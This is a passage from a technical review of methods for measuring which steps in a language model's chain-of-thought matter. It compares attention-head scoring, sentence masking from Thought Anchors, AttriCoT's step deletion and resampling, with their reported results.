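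An even smaller follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, removed receiver heads while resampling a single problem 12 times. Planning sentences became twice as important and calculations became less important, but removing the heads had no significant effect in Qwen3-14B. This sample is too small to establish either result.

Two studies of attention from the final answer give better reasons to think that some heads attend to steps because of their content. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined three distilled R1 models and found heads whose attention moves forward through the trace as the model writes its answer. This movement appears as a sloping line on an attention map, whereas a sink appears as a vertical one. The study illustrates the pattern with one head per model and three math problems. It also warns that summed attention is biased toward longer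 segments.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, tested whether attention can separate essential steps from redundant ones. They used 300 fairly easy math problems and kept only the steps that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labeled the same way. For each head, they scored a step by adding up the attention from all tokens of the final solution and averaging it over the step's tokens. The best head scored the essential step above the redundant one in 95% of pairs in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 96% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Most heads did no better than chance, and combining several of the best heads added little.

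These results show that a mean over tokens can work well with the right head. The labels record which steps other models marked as essential, but Nie and colleagues also removed steps from traces on harder problems and had the model write a new solution. Removing the highest-scoring 30% of steps hurt accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring 30% had little effect. A head that gave the same attention to every delimiter couldn't separate these steps by content, but it might separate them by position if redundant checks usually come after the essential work. A comparison with a simple preference for early steps would settle this.

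Nie and colleagues then used the scores to train models to reason more briefly. Averaged over six math tests, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and its traces shrank from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. Most of this improvement came from the underlying training method, which penalizes long answers without using attention and reached 62.2% accuracy with 4,046 tokens on its own. Adding the attention scores cut the length by another 23% at almost the same accuracy, so they carry useful information about redundancy, though much less than the overall improvement suggests.

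### What masking a sentence misses

Attention masking seems to avoid the problems of averaging because it covers every token of a sentence at once. In the case study, masking sentence 12, which introduces a recheck of the model's first answer, affected sentence 43, where the model gets a different result. But masking can miss influence that has already passed into later text.

One route is through the words of a later sentence. Sentence 32 calculates the decimal value 419,430, and sentence 33 repeats it. If the model needs the number in sentence 39 but can't attend to sentence 32, it can get the number from sentence 33. Masking sentence 32 would then show almost no effect, even though the model might never have written the number in sentence 33 without the calculation. Resampling sentence 32 would include this indirect effect.

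A sentence can also influence later text through the internal representations of other tokens. Suppose the period after a sentence has stored the sentence's content, and a later head gives the period a weight of 0.20 and the words a total of 0.02. Masking only the words, and only for that head, removes the 0.02 but leaves the stored content available. Masking the period too still leaves copies of the content in any later tokens that attended to it. Bogdan and colleagues prevent this by blocking attention to the sentence from all later text, but this gives the model unfamiliar input, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

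### Removing steps instead of masking them

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method called AttriCoT that deletes steps from the text. They delete each sentence of the prompt and each step of the trace in turn, keep everything else, and measure the average log-probability of the tokens in every later step. They then fit a linear model:

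$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\,\mathbb{1}[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau t}\,\mathbb{1}[y_\tau \text{ present}].$$

Here $x_s$ is a part of the prompt, $y_t$ is a step of the trace, and $\beta_{\tau t}$ is the influence of step $\tau$ on step $t$. Covering a prompt with $S$ parts and an output with $T$ steps takes $S+T$ runs, and each run gives information about all later steps.

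In the default version, each run removes exactly one part, which gives just enough distinct measurements to determine the linear model's coefficients. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, $\beta_{\tau t}$ is simply the drop in log-probability when step $\tau$ is deleted. The linear fit matters more in a second version, which makes twice as many runs and deletes two parts at once in half of them.

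Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked earlier parts, up to 20% of them, and measuring how far the log-probability of the target step fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for school math problems; higher is better. "Masking method" is the sentence-to-sentence method from *Thought Anchors*, which measures changes with the KL divergence.

| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
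|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, twice as many runs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Masking method, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Masking method, without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best result from asking a language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| AttriCoT's attention-based variant | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

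*Thought Anchors* describes taking the logarithm of the KL divergence, but its published code omits this step, and the version without the logarithm did better in all four models. AttriCoT beat that version by 3% to 19% on this set of questions and by 9% to 21% on three others. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT led by at most 4%, and with Qwen3-8B the masking method was slightly ahead (292.4 against 291.7).

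Wei and colleagues' test favors AttriCoT because both measure the log-probability of a written step after deleting text. The KL divergence counts any change in the model's predictions, including changes among words the model didn't write, and doesn't show whether a step made a later one more or less likely. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, a sentence adding up a count of 187 lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. A KL-based method could rank that sentence high for the recheck, but deleting it would make the recheck more probable and lower the method's score on the test.

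The attention-based variant was meant to require less computation. It sets the attention weights on a step to zero in one layer, rescales the others to sum to 1, and passes the result to the output through a shortcut that skips any later layers. Even with the best layer, its results were only about 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT's. Wei and colleagues note that the variant doesn't account for how the removed step had already changed the keys and values of later steps, so any content stored at a later delimiter stays available. The poor results can't be attributed to this alone, because the variant also changes attention in only one layer and skips any later layers.

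Deleting a step, like masking it, can't show how the later text would have changed, because the words of all later steps stay fixed. AttriCoT explains why the model gave this particular trace a high probability. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because the text up to any sentence can continue in many ways and a single trace follows only one of them. A step can have little effect on the wording of the next steps and still determine which answer the model usually reaches.
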